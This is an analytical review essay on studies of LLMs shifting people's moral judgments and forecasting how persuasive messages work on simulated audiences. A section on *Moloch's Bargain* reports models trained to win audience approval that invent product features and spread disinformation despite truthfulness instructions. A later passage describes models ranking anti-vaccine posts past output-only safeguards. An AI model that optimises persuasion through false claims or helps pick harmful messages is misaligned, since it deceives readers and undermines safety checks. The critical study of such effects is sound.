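Anna and Ben accept harm equally often in the dilemmas where it does more good. But Ben accepts it just as often when it achieves little, so outcomes don't seem to influence him.

D becomes unreliable when U is high, because its formula then divides by a small number. Someone who rejects every harm that isn't worth it, and one in ten of those that are, has a U of 0.9 and a D of 1. If she changes one answer and accepts a harm that isn't worth it, her D drops to 0.5. For someone who always goes by outcomes, D is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude five such people from their two studies, and these would have included anyone the outcome-based model had persuaded to judge entirely by outcomes.

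### Talking to a model with fixed principles

In Study 1, 124 people first judged the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules or one that argued from outcomes. Participants discussed every dilemma with the model, exchanging about two and a half messages on each, and then made their own judgment. Two weeks later, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The table shows average scores in standardised units, where 0 is the average across both groups and all three sessions.

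| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based model** | | | |
| Inclination to follow rules (D) | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Inclination to weigh outcomes (U) | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| **Outcome-based model** | | | |
| Inclination to follow rules (D) | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Inclination to weigh outcomes (U) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Talking with each model raised the inclination its output supported and had little effect on the other. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by d = 0.90 in following rules and d = 0.98 in weighing outcomes. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.98 means that a random person from the outcome-based group would score higher on weighing outcomes than a random person from the rule-based group about 76% of the time. Two weeks later, the differences were d = 0.53 and d = 0.73, which lowered the 76% to about 70%.

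Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, although the difference in rule-following shrank by about two fifths. They also suggest that the influence on outcome-based thinking lasts longer, because only the fall in rule-following was statistically significant. But the two falls, 0.23 and 0.16, are too similar to support much of a distinction.

Study 1 had no control group without a model, so comparing its two groups shows that the models had different effects, but not how much either one changed people's judgments. Repeating the dilemmas could have changed some answers by itself, though it seems unlikely to have increased rule-following in one group and attention to outcomes in the other.

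Study 2 added a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Among 274 Americans, the rule-based model raised rule-following by d = 0.77 compared with the control group, and the outcome-based model raised attention to outcomes by d = 0.67. The rule-based model also reduced attention to outcomes by d = 0.75, which it had not clearly done in Study 1.

Whether participants changed their principles is less certain. They gave their verdict on each dilemma just after discussing it with the model, so someone who took its advice 20 times would get the same score as someone who had adopted its philosophy. The result two weeks later is better evidence, but participants were answering the same dilemmas and may have remembered their earlier answers. Asking about 20 new dilemmas would have been a stronger test.

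### From dilemmas to policies

Study 2 did include new topics. After the dilemmas, participants imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, including legal euthanasia, a ban on private gun ownership, the death penalty and compulsory organ donation. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with each policy and how willing they were to vote for it. The models had discussed only the dilemmas.

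Lyu and colleagues report indirect effects, which estimate how much the conversations changed policy views by changing moral inclinations. They multiply the model's effect on an inclination by the association between that inclination and the policy rating. The rule-based model's indirect effect on agreement was negative for all 11 policies, ranging from −0.20 points for the death penalty, which could be due to chance, to −0.52 for abortion rights. For compulsory organ donation, it was −0.43. The effects on voting were similar. The outcome-based model had no detectable indirect effect on any policy.

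The association between inclinations and policy views is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody randomly assigned people an inclination. Some participants may be reluctant to approve of anything. They would reject more harms in the dilemmas, which raises D, and also reject more policies, without either response causing the other. Comparing the average policy ratings of the randomly assigned groups would avoid this problem, since it requires no assumption about how the conversations had their effect.

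The researchers propose that people who follow rules would rather leave things as they are than approve an act that might be wrong. That would explain why both gun restrictions and the death penalty lost support. But every policy in the study was new, so we can't tell from the results whether participants disliked change or objected to these particular policies. Asking half the participants about repealing such laws would help separate the two explanations.

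The outcome-based model may have moved people in opposite directions without changing the average. Lyu and colleagues had predicted no consistent shift, because two people who both care about consequences can expect different ones. After the same conversation, one person might turn against gun restrictions because she expects more burglaries, while another comes to support them because he expects fewer suicides. These shifts would cancel out in the average but would probably spread out the ratings, which the researchers could check by comparing the ratings' standard deviation with the control group's.

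### Who was moved more

Lyu and colleagues did not test which kinds of people changed most, but their standard deviations may reflect differences in how people responded. In Study 1, the average for rule-following (D) barely changed among people who talked to the outcome-based model, yet its standard deviation rose from 0.77 to 1.14. Study 2 shows the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 1.20 in that group and 0.81 in the control group. Perhaps the model made some people more attached to rules and others less, but the formula for D would also produce this pattern without any such split, because the model raised U and so made D less reliable.

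The scores for weighing outcomes do not have this problem, since U is a subtraction. In Study 2, their average was 0.61 higher with the outcome-based model than without any model, and their standard deviation was 1.04 rather than 0.77. If the model's effects followed a bell curve and were independent of the scores people would have had without it, the effects had a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the model made roughly 19% of people weigh outcomes less. Both assumptions are doubtful, and sampling error alone could put that share between about 5% and 25%. Still, an average effect this large doesn't mean that everyone moved in the same direction.

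The studies may also have lost some people who reacted badly, since 34 of the 160 recruited for Study 1 did not finish all three sessions.

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, studied who changes their mind. They tested 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 on the footbridge dilemma and the switch dilemma, in which pulling a lever diverts the trolley and kills one person instead of five. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). They then watched a recording of ChatGPT generating a counterargument to their answer, read the counterargument aloud and rated the sacrifice again.

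| Crossed to the other side of the scale | Younger | Older | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch dilemma | 23% | 39% | 32% |
| Footbridge dilemma | 32% | 41% | 37% |

In a study by Tamura and colleagues, more than 30% of participants reversed their judgment in each dilemma after reading an AI-generated case for the opposite side. No comparison group received the same kind of argument from a person, so the result doesn't show that AI is better than people at changing moral judgments. The study also had no group that answered twice without reading an argument. Some people who wavered between 3 and 4, on either side of the scale's midpoint, would have reversed their judgment anyway. Before showing participants the opposing case, an experimenter also reminded them of their first answer, and they may have taken this as a hint to reconsider.

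Older people reversed their judgments more often, but the overall age difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In the footbridge dilemma, the gap was about 8 points, plus or minus 17. Age was also confounded with experience, since 84% of younger participants had used a language model before, compared with 12% of older ones. Older people who reversed their footbridge judgment scored lower on most tests of cognitive function than those who didn't, but there was no such pattern in the switch dilemma.

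Neither trust in AI nor experience with it predicted who would reverse their decision. People who found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it in both dilemmas, and people with little confidence in their first answer were more likely to do so in the switch dilemma. Asking about confidence beforehand could help a forecaster. But low confidence, like personality in the study by Lukin and colleagues, may only predict whose answers would change anyway.

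The study's measures also hide backfire. Someone who moved from 2 to 1 after reading the counterargument counts as not having reversed. The other measure records how far ratings moved but not the direction, so a person who moved one point away from the counterargument counts the same as a person who moved one point toward it. A table of each participant's first and second ratings would at least show how many moved in each direction.

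### Whether dilemma answers predict conduct

Apart from the recycling experiment, these studies mostly record what people say about right and wrong. Lyu and colleagues defend this partly by citing a 2019 experiment by Dickinson and Masclet, which used ethical dilemmas to predict antisocial choices with real money at stake. In 2018, however, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets had people choose between letting five mice receive a painful electric shock and giving it to one mouse instead. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know that. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did, although Plunkett and Greene disputed the interpretation a year later.

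Even a strong correlation between people's answers to moral dilemmas and their conduct would not show that a chatbot can change their conduct by changing their answers. Upbringing, for example, might make people both more likely to follow rules in dilemmas and more honest with money. A chatbot that persuaded someone to give a rule-based answer to a trolley problem would not change her upbringing, so she might behave just as she did before.

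The remedy is to randomly assign participants to talk to a rule-based model, an outcome-based model or no model, and then observe a choice with real consequences. For example, an evaluator could invite all of them to join the organ donor register and count who signs up. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that the rule-based model would reduce support for a law that makes donation compulsory. But they give no strong reason to expect fewer people to volunteer as donors, and someone who has just spent an hour discussing their duties to others might be more willing to sign up.

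## Forecasting the average effect of a message

Before running an experiment like that, an evaluator would want a rough idea of the result. She could ask people who write persuasive messages for a living to predict it, or use a language model to simulate the audience's responses. Either is much cheaper than recruiting a thousand participants, and researchers have checked both methods against the results of many finished experiments.

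### How well people predict which message works

Campaign planners often show draft messages to a small group and ask which seems most persuasive. *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe, 2018) compared such ratings with measurements of actual persuasion for 151 pairs of messages. The message rated more persuasive was actually more persuasive in 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Tools like the digital twins of Han and colleagues predict how effective a person would find a message, so even a perfect prediction would be a weak guide to the message's actual effect.

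Political professionals don't seem to predict the effects of messages much better than ordinary people do. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 messages about 21 political topics, then asked political practitioners and ordinary people to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance.

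Forecasters may be more skilled than these results suggest, because the experiments used to score them sometimes rank messages wrongly. Suppose the average effects of rival messages vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and researchers test each message on 100 people. The better message will come out ahead in only about 67% of pairs, so even a forecaster who knew every true effect would score about 67%. With 1,000 people per message, she would score about 85%. A hit rate of 58% could therefore reflect some skill, though probably not enough to justify skipping the experiment.

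Forecasts improve when researchers average them, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked 119 experts to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' pooled forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts and 0.07 for those of the earlier GPT-3.5. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the forecasters share, such as expecting messages to have larger effects than they do.

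### How a simulated audience produces a forecast

To forecast the effect of the argument for presumed consent, a researcher first draws a profile from her target population, such as a 58-year-old white woman with a college degree who votes Republican and calls herself moderate. The researcher gives the model this profile, the argument and the survey question with its answer options, and records the answer. She repeats this for a thousand profiles, then does it all again with the neutral description in place of the argument. She averages the answers in each condition and subtracts the neutral description's average from the argument's. If 55% of the simulated readers of the argument support the policy, against 43% of the simulated control group, she forecasts an effect of 12 percentage points.

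Simulating people costs almost nothing, so she could use 10,000 per condition and report a margin of error of about 1.4 points. That margin would describe only how precisely she had measured the model's predictions. If the model predicts incorrectly how people react to arguments about organ donation, a larger simulation will produce the same error with a smaller margin around it.

The researcher can also give the model the same profile twice, once with the argument and once without. Both answers are only the model's predictions, so this doesn't solve the fundamental problem of causal inference.

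### Seventy experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published the best-known test of this method in *Nature* in July 2026. They assembled 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The original researchers had all preregistered their plans before running the studies, so the archive should contain fewer flukes than the literature as a whole.

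GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the measured effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that weren't public when the model's training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result. Some open-weight models also did well. Combining the model's forecasts with people's gave better forecasts than either alone, according to a commentary on the study by Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology.

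The forecasts were also much too large. Bickley says that GPT-4 predicted effects around twice the real size, and the German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* that human forecasters overestimated the effects too. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) used three models to repeat 156 psychology experiments. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but with larger effect sizes than the human participants had shown.

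If forecasts exaggerate effects by a constant factor, multiplying them all by the same number corrects them. In the 2024 preprint of the *Nature* study, which used a slightly different set of experiments, the correlation was 0.85, and multiplying every forecast by 0.56 cut the typical error from 10.9 points to 5.3. The same correction would lower the 12-point forecast for presumed consent to 6.7 points, close to the 6 points in the imaginary experiment.

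The remaining error is large for a message like this one. If forecast errors follow a bell curve and the 5.3 applies here, the 95% prediction interval runs from about −4 to 17 points, which includes both a slight drop in support and a gain almost three times the true effect. The factor of 0.56 also comes from American survey experiments, and models may not exaggerate by the same amount in other countries or for other kinds of message.

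Forecasts of how the effect differs between groups were less accurate. In the preprint, predicted differences by gender, ethnicity and party had only weak raw correlations with the measured ones. In Cui and colleagues' study, models reproduced 46% to 63% of interactions, well below the rate for main effects. Part of the reason is that experiments measure such differences imprecisely. If the true difference between two halves of an audience had a standard deviation of only 1 point across many experiments the size of the presumed-consent one, even perfect forecasts would have a correlation of about 0.22 with the measured differences. A low raw correlation is therefore only weak evidence that a model predicts group differences poorly, though it doesn't show that the model predicts them well. Bickley adds that the *Nature* study found some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican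 samples.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

The *Nature* study found that people's pooled forecasts were fairly accurate, while Broockman and colleagues found that people could barely pick the better message. Pooling explains part of the difference. Another part may be that a forecaster can do well on a correlation across 70 different studies by knowing which studies produce large effects, even if she can't rank the messages within any of them.

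In the invented example below, each study tests three messages. The first is about abortion, where most people have already made up their minds. The second is about an obscure zoning rule, and the third gives people a fact that they are then asked about.

| Study | Message | Forecast effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | A | 2 | 0 |
| | B | 1 | 1 |
| | C | 0 | 2 |
| Zoning rule | D | 7 | 5 |
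| | E | 6 | 6 |
| | F | 5 | 7 |
| New fact | G | 12 | 10 |
| | H | 11 | 11 |
| | I | 10 | 12 |

Across all nine messages, the correlation between forecast and measured effect is 0.92. Within each study it is −1, so a campaign that used these forecasts to choose among a study's messages would pick the least effective one every time. The forecasts correctly reflect that views on abortion are harder to change than views on zoning, but this doesn't help an abortion campaign choose its message.

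Lippert and colleagues found a very high correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the actual effects within a single study, but that study covered emotions and social perceptions rather than rival arguments for the same policy. Megastudies are closer to what a campaign needs, because each one tests many interventions at once, usually on the same outcome. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies. The correlations were lower than in their main archive, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

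The drop is what we would expect if the model predicted differences between topics better than differences between messages on the same topic. But some of the megastudies took place in the field rather than in surveys, and the preprint had already found weaker results for field studies, which could explain part of the drop. The most useful figure for a campaign would be the average correlation within each study, corrected for measurement noise. A campaign could also count how often the model picks the more effective of two messages on the same topic, and compare that directly with O'Keefe's 58%.

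### Predicting what people do outside surveys

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested forecasts of behaviour in ordinary life. They narrowed 6,544 papers from leading economics journals to 276 that reported field experiments, on subjects such as job discrimination, school incentives and household finances. Claude 3 Opus extracted each paper's set-up and its conclusions, 1,261 in all. It then wrote two false alternatives to each conclusion, one reversing the direction and one denying any relationship. For example, if a paper had found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that vouchers increase it and that they are unrelated to it.

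Another model then read the set-up and chose one of the three. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time when it first reasoned about the deciding factors, and 75% when it answered directly. GPT-3.5 was right 61% of the time without the reasoning step.

Random guessing would get 33%, but the fair comparison is probably higher. Journals tend to publish experiments that found a relationship, so a forecaster who never chose "no relationship" could be right about half the time without knowing any economics. The test also ignored the size of effects, which an evaluator needs when deciding how many participants to recruit. The researchers removed figures from the conclusions, so "increases income by 30%" became "increases income".

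The researchers asked the framework each question 20 times. It got 71% of the conclusions right nearly every time and 18% wrong nearly every time. So when its answers were consistent, they were wrong for about one in five conclusions. A forecaster therefore can't confirm an answer by asking the model again and getting the same one.

Accuracy was highest for papers published in 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. The researchers take this as evidence against memorisation. This evidence is only partly convincing, because economists often circulate a working paper for years before a journal publishes it, so the training data may include earlier versions of these papers.

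There is only thin evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were especially hard to predict. If true, the claim would be bad news for anyone forecasting the effects of moral messages. The researchers had Claude label each conclusion by topic and by whether its tone was positive or negative. No topic by itself had a significant effect on accuracy, but some combinations of topic and tone did. For example, most versions of the framework did better on positive conclusions about ethnicity than on negative ones. In the most accurate version, though, topic and tone together explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy, which could easily be chance. The analysis also left out 306 conclusions that Claude's content filter blocked from being labeled, and these may have included the most sensitive ones.

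Newer models did better in this test, but that may not hold for every kind of forecast. *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, an article in The Decoder, describes a study of about 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments. The study found that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at imitating people, and that this effect grows with each generation of models. The two results are compatible because picking the most likely conclusion is a reasoning problem, which assistants are trained to solve, while a simulated audience has to include people who reason badly or aren't paying attention.

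### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Before anyone has run an experiment, a researcher can't check a forecast of its effect. She can check whether a model's simulated people answer like real ones, but a model that passes this test may still get the effect wrong. If it predicts that people who read the message will give the same answers as the control group, it can come close to the readers' real answers and still miss the whole effect. A model can also predict the effect correctly while getting the levels of support wrong. If true support is 40% without the message and 46% with it, a model that predicts 30% and 36% is off by 10 points each time but gets the 6-point effect exactly right.

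Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that a model can predict people's responses well and still estimate the effect of a message poorly. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received each participant's profile and predicted that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action. The researchers compared the models with two standard regressions, which are formulas fitted to human data.

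| Average error on a 100-point scale | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a person's answer | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Predicting the average effect | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The models predicted people's answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors on the average effect were about twice as large. Across countries, the two kinds of error had a correlation of 0.10, so knowing where a model gives realistic answers doesn't help much in predicting where it forecasts effects well.

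Li and Ji then compared several ways of prompting the models, using data from the control group, to see which gave the most realistic answers, as a careful researcher might before a new campaign. Showing the model how similar people had responded gave the most realistic answers, but it made the forecasts of effects worse in 8 of 9 cases. For environmental action, Claude's error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt, which told the models to work through a theory of how values lead to environmental behaviour, improved the forecasts of effects in 8 of 9 cases, but a researcher looking only at realism would have had no consistent reason to choose it.

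Action was consistently the hardest outcome to forecast. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with environmental action among the participants, but 0.39 in the GPT simulation, and some prompts pushed the simulated correlation higher. The models seem to overstate how closely action follows belief, and the petition experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues also gave reason to doubt that people who are convinced will act. When Li and Ji rewrote some of the messages to remove or reverse their persuasive force, the forecasts for beliefs and policy views generally moved in the right direction, but the forecasts for action moved erratically.

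The comparison slightly favors the regressions, because they were fitted to human data and the models were not. All three models were also cheap and well behind the best available in 2026. A stronger model might forecast effects better, but realistic answers from it would not be evidence of better forecasts.

### Correcting forecasts with human data

One common approach is to show that a model reproduces human results in a related setting, and then treat simulated and human participants as interchangeable. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this approach heuristic, and Li and Ji's results are a good reason to avoid it. Another preprint, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, concludes that simulated samples sometimes approximate human behaviour but are unreliable. It mainly studies ways of using the predictions other than as substitutes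 for people.

A campaign with 200 draft arguments could test 20 of them on people, compare the results with the model's forecasts, and correct the forecasts for the other 180 accordingly. It would learn whether the model can rank these arguments at all, and how much the model exaggerates effects on this topic, instead of relying on a factor of 0.56 from someone else's archive. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues train models directly on people's responses in 210 past experiments, which improved the models' simulations of new experiments.

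A corrected forecast could save an evaluator the cost of a small pilot study. If the preprint's figure applied to the presumed-consent experiment, the forecast would have a typical error of 5.3 points, about the same as a pilot with 175 people reading the argument and 175 in the control group. The evaluator would still need the main experiment, which had 2,000 participants and a standard error of about 2.2 points.

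### When the forecast becomes the target

So far the forecaster has been predicting the effect of messages somebody else wrote. A campaign could also have a model write hundreds of messages and send the one with the best forecast. That forecast will almost certainly be too high.

Suppose that the average effects of arguments on some topic have a mean of 4 points and a standard deviation of 3, and that each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. If a campaign picks the argument with the highest forecast out of 100, the forecast will typically be about 19 points and the true effect about 8. That is still better than picking at random, which would get 4 points on average. But the campaign has mostly selected for errors in the argument's favour, so if it plans on 19 points, it will typically overestimate the effect by about 11.

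*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over a simulated audience with sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions of each message. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people, who each commented on both versions and chose one. The researchers trained the model to write more like the version most of the audience had chosen and, in one form of the training, also to predict the comments.

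After that second form of training, the models' messages beat those of the untrained models in 50.5% to 57.5% of contests, depending on the task and the model. El and Zou checked one of these gains with people. The trained Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of contests before the simulated audience, and human readers preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated audience therefore forecast the average preference very well in the one case they tested, though the test did not measure whether readers would buy the product.

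The researchers then used GPT-4o to look for unrequested changes. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before and after the same form of training.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
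| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten figures rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention it. In another, it reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news article said at least 78.

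El and Zou's abstract makes these changes sound larger than they are. It reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, and doesn't mention that Llama's rate fell. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the 14.0% rise is about 3 more misleading pitches in 1,024. Qwen's disinformation clearly increased. Most of the other changes are small enough that each could be due to chance, though chance is less likely to explain so many increases together.

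The set-up may encourage false claims. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, not the product descriptions, so they could not tell that the silicone was made up. A false claim that made a pitch sound better could therefore only gain votes. The people who compared the pitches judged them in much the same way, so their agreement with the simulated audience gives no reassurance that the claims were true. Neither audience was asked to predict what a real buyer would think after seeing the product.

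People can also use forecasts to do harm deliberately. Bickley describes a test in the *Nature* study of whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. A model might refuse to write such a post but still help someone pick the most damaging one from posts that other people have written. Safeguards that check only for harmful text in a model's output would miss this, because the output is a ranking.

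## Forecasting the spread of responses

A policy that most people mildly favour has different prospects from one that half the country loves and the other half hates, even if average support is the same. A campaign may therefore want to forecast the distribution of readers' answers as well as the change in the average. A language model can forecast this distribution, but its accuracy depends heavily on how the forecaster asks for it.

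### Why repeated answers are too similar

The obvious method is to ask a model the same question many times and treat the answers as coming from different people. The answers vary because the model picks each word partly at random from those it computes as likely. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely word, and at 1 it picks each word with the probability it computed.

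That probability need not match the share of people who would give the answer. A model might compute an 85% chance that "wrong" is the best reply to a moral question when only 30% of people would choose it. Asking the model 500 times would measure the 85% quite precisely but would not bring the forecast closer to 30%.

Telling the model to answer as a random member of the public helps less than we might expect. Each request is separate, so the model has no record of having already played 400 people who answered "wrong". If it plays the most typical person every time, a forecaster who makes 500 requests gets the same person 500 times.

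### Four ways to ask about one scenario

Suppose a surgeon takes the kidneys of a man who died without saying whether he wanted to donate them. People rate this from 1 (very wrong) to 5 (very right), and a forecaster wants to predict their answers. She could use any of these methods:

- Repeated sampling: she asks the model for a rating 500 times.
- Persona prompting: she describes 500 different people to the model and asks how each would answer.
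- Proportion prompting: she asks once what share of people would choose each answer.
- Mean and standard deviation: she asks the model for these two numbers, say 2.5 and 1.2. She then draws a bell curve with those values, cuts it off at the ends of the scale and rounds to the nearest answer.

The figures below are invented, but the errors are typical of each method.

| | Very wrong | Wrong | Neither | Right | Very right | Total variation | Earth mover's distance |
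|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Repeated sampling | 0% | 85% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 55% | 0.95 |
| Persona prompting | 0% | 60% | 15% | 25% | 0% | 35% | 0.45 |
| Proportion prompting | 15% | 45% | 15% | 20% | 5% | 15% | 0.25 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 11% | 34% | 34% | 18% | 3% | 18% | 0.30 |

Persona prompting gives some variety, because the model may predict that a devout reader and a secular one will disagree. But it tends to give the typical answer for each kind of person, so it misses the disagreement among devout readers. The bell curve puts too many people in the middle, and would do even worse if the audience were split into two camps. Proportion prompting can represent any pattern, if the model can produce sensible percentages.

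### How closely the forecasts match people

Dillion and colleagues compared these methods on two datasets. In the first, 727 Americans rated 144 short moral scenarios on a scale from −4 to 4. Half the scenarios came from earlier studies. The researchers rewrote the other half to change who was harmed or helped, how vulnerable they were, or what the person acting intended, so that a model could not simply recall published results.

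Before looking at the spread, the researchers compared the models' ratings with people's average ratings and found correlations from 0.93 (GPT-3.5) to 0.97 (GPT-5). These are very high, but it is fairly easy to predict that people will rate cruelty below kindness. GPT-5's typical error was still about 1 point, while the averages from two random halves of the human ratings differed by only 0.23.

The second dataset came from the International Social Survey Programme, which asked people in 32 countries about family life and gender roles. The main analysis used 36 questions with fixed answers, such as a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The survey's organisers released the data after the two models tested on it had finished training. Here the correlations with average answers were much lower, at 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3 when the researchers compared each country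 separately. GPT-4.1's correlation was 0.69 in the United States and 0.34 in Japan.

The next table shows how far each method's forecast was from the distribution of people's answers. The first number in each cell is total variation distance and the second is earth mover's distance. The survey columns pool all 32 countries.

| | GPT-5, scenarios | Average of four models, scenarios | GPT-4.1, survey | Llama 3.3, survey |
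|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.54 / 1.10 | 0.61 / 1.22 | 0.52 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Persona prompting | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.37 / 0.60 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.30 / 0.65 | 0.33 / 0.80 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.30 / 0.47 |
| Proportion prompting | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.42 / 1.32 | 0.13 / 0.28 | 0.24 / 0.50 |
| Average of the last two forecasts | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.33 / 0.90 | 0.17 / 0.27 | 0.25 / 0.44 |

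Asking directly about the distribution usually worked much better than repeated sampling. The main exception was that proportion prompting had a slightly worse earth mover's distance when averaged over the four models. This was due to GPT-3.5 and the small open-weight model Qwen-3-32B, and Qwen gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Asking for a mean and standard deviation is safer with a weak model. Dillion and colleagues also tried asking for further details, such as whether the answers would have two peaks, but on average this did worse than asking for the mean and standard deviation alone.

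The scenario test was somewhat unfair to repeated sampling because the prompt for that method asked for the model's own moral rating, while the other prompts asked how a sample of people would answer. In the survey test, the researchers fixed this by telling the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, but repeated sampling still did almost as badly.

The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as the same bell curve for every scenario. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of GPT-5's success comes from predicting which scenarios divide people and how much from predicting that people's answers vary at all.

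### Predicting one person's answer

Dillion and colleagues also tested how well persona prompting predicted individual participants' answers to the survey. They gave Llama 3.3 the sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and urban or rural residence of 16,000 participants, and compared its predictions with their actual answers. The correlation was 0.28, so the predictions accounted for about 8% of the variation in answers.

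Even that probably overstates how much the model captured about each person. The correlation pools all 36 questions, so a model could score above zero by predicting the same answer for everyone on a given question, as long as it predicted more agreement on the questions that get more. A forecaster who wants to predict how two readers will differ on one question needs the correlation within that question, which could well be lower.

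Richer descriptions of the audience may help. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes an experiment in which Park and colleagues gave a model transcripts of long interviews with 1,000 people. The model predicted their answers to a large American survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. However, few campaigns can interview their readers at length, and repeating one's opinions differs from reacting to a new argument.

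### Whether a model can tell when it is wrong

A forecaster could tolerate some bad forecasts if the model's stated confidence showed which ones they were. Dillion and colleagues asked three GPT models to rate, from 1 to 7, how confident they were in each moral rating. GPT-3.5 made somewhat smaller errors when it reported more confidence (a correlation of −0.21), but GPT-4o mini made larger ones (0.20), and for GPT-5 there was almost no relationship (−0.02). GPT-5's confidence was more informative about its proportion forecasts, where higher confidence went with smaller errors, although for GPT-3.5 it went with larger ones.

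The models were better at predicting where people would disagree. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation of responses correlated at 0.53 with the actual values, and its estimates of how confusing people would find a scenario correlated at 0.81 with their ratings. Evaluators could use these estimates to remove unclear questions before paying people to answer them. Some scenarios in an earlier study by Schröder and colleagues were unclear, including one in which somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten.

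### Disagreement is not a difference in effect

Nobody in these tests read a persuasive message, so the results concern how people disagree about a scenario, not how differently a message changes their views. Whether people disagree strongly or nearly agree about the surgeon, an argument might move them all by the same amount or in opposite directions.

A forecaster could ask a model for two distributions, one for people who read the argument and one for people who didn't, and subtract one from the other. But GPT-5's best forecasts still put about 27% of people in the wrong answer category, and the argument for presumed consent changed support by only 6 points. If the two forecasts contained much the same errors, the errors would cancel in the subtraction, but Dillion and colleagues' data can't show whether this would happen.

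Even if a model correctly forecast 40% support without the argument and 46% with it, the share of readers the argument repelled could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. The model could also estimate that share directly, perhaps at 6%, but no experiment could check the estimate.

### Simulated consumers

Some companies already use simulated audiences to test logos and advertisements. Tsai and Lai (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, repeated six well-known marketing experiments with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini. Each simulated consumer had an age, a gender and a location. Neither model reproduced more than two of the six human effects. In one experiment, people had rated a sofa as more comfortable when its brand had a circular logo, but GPT-4o mini rated it as more comfortable when the logo was angular.

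The researchers then checked whether the effects differed with the age or gender they had assigned, and found almost no differences. There may have been none to find, since logos may affect men and women in much the same way, and three of the six studies used only undergraduates, whose ages barely vary. Still, a company couldn't use such an audience to work out which customers would respond differently.

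The narrow spread of the simulated consumers' ratings is clearer evidence of a problem. Where the original studies reported a standard deviation, the standard deviation of the simulated ratings was on average between a third and a half as large. In one condition, every simulated consumer gave the same rating. Raising the temperature did not help in the one study where the researchers tried it.

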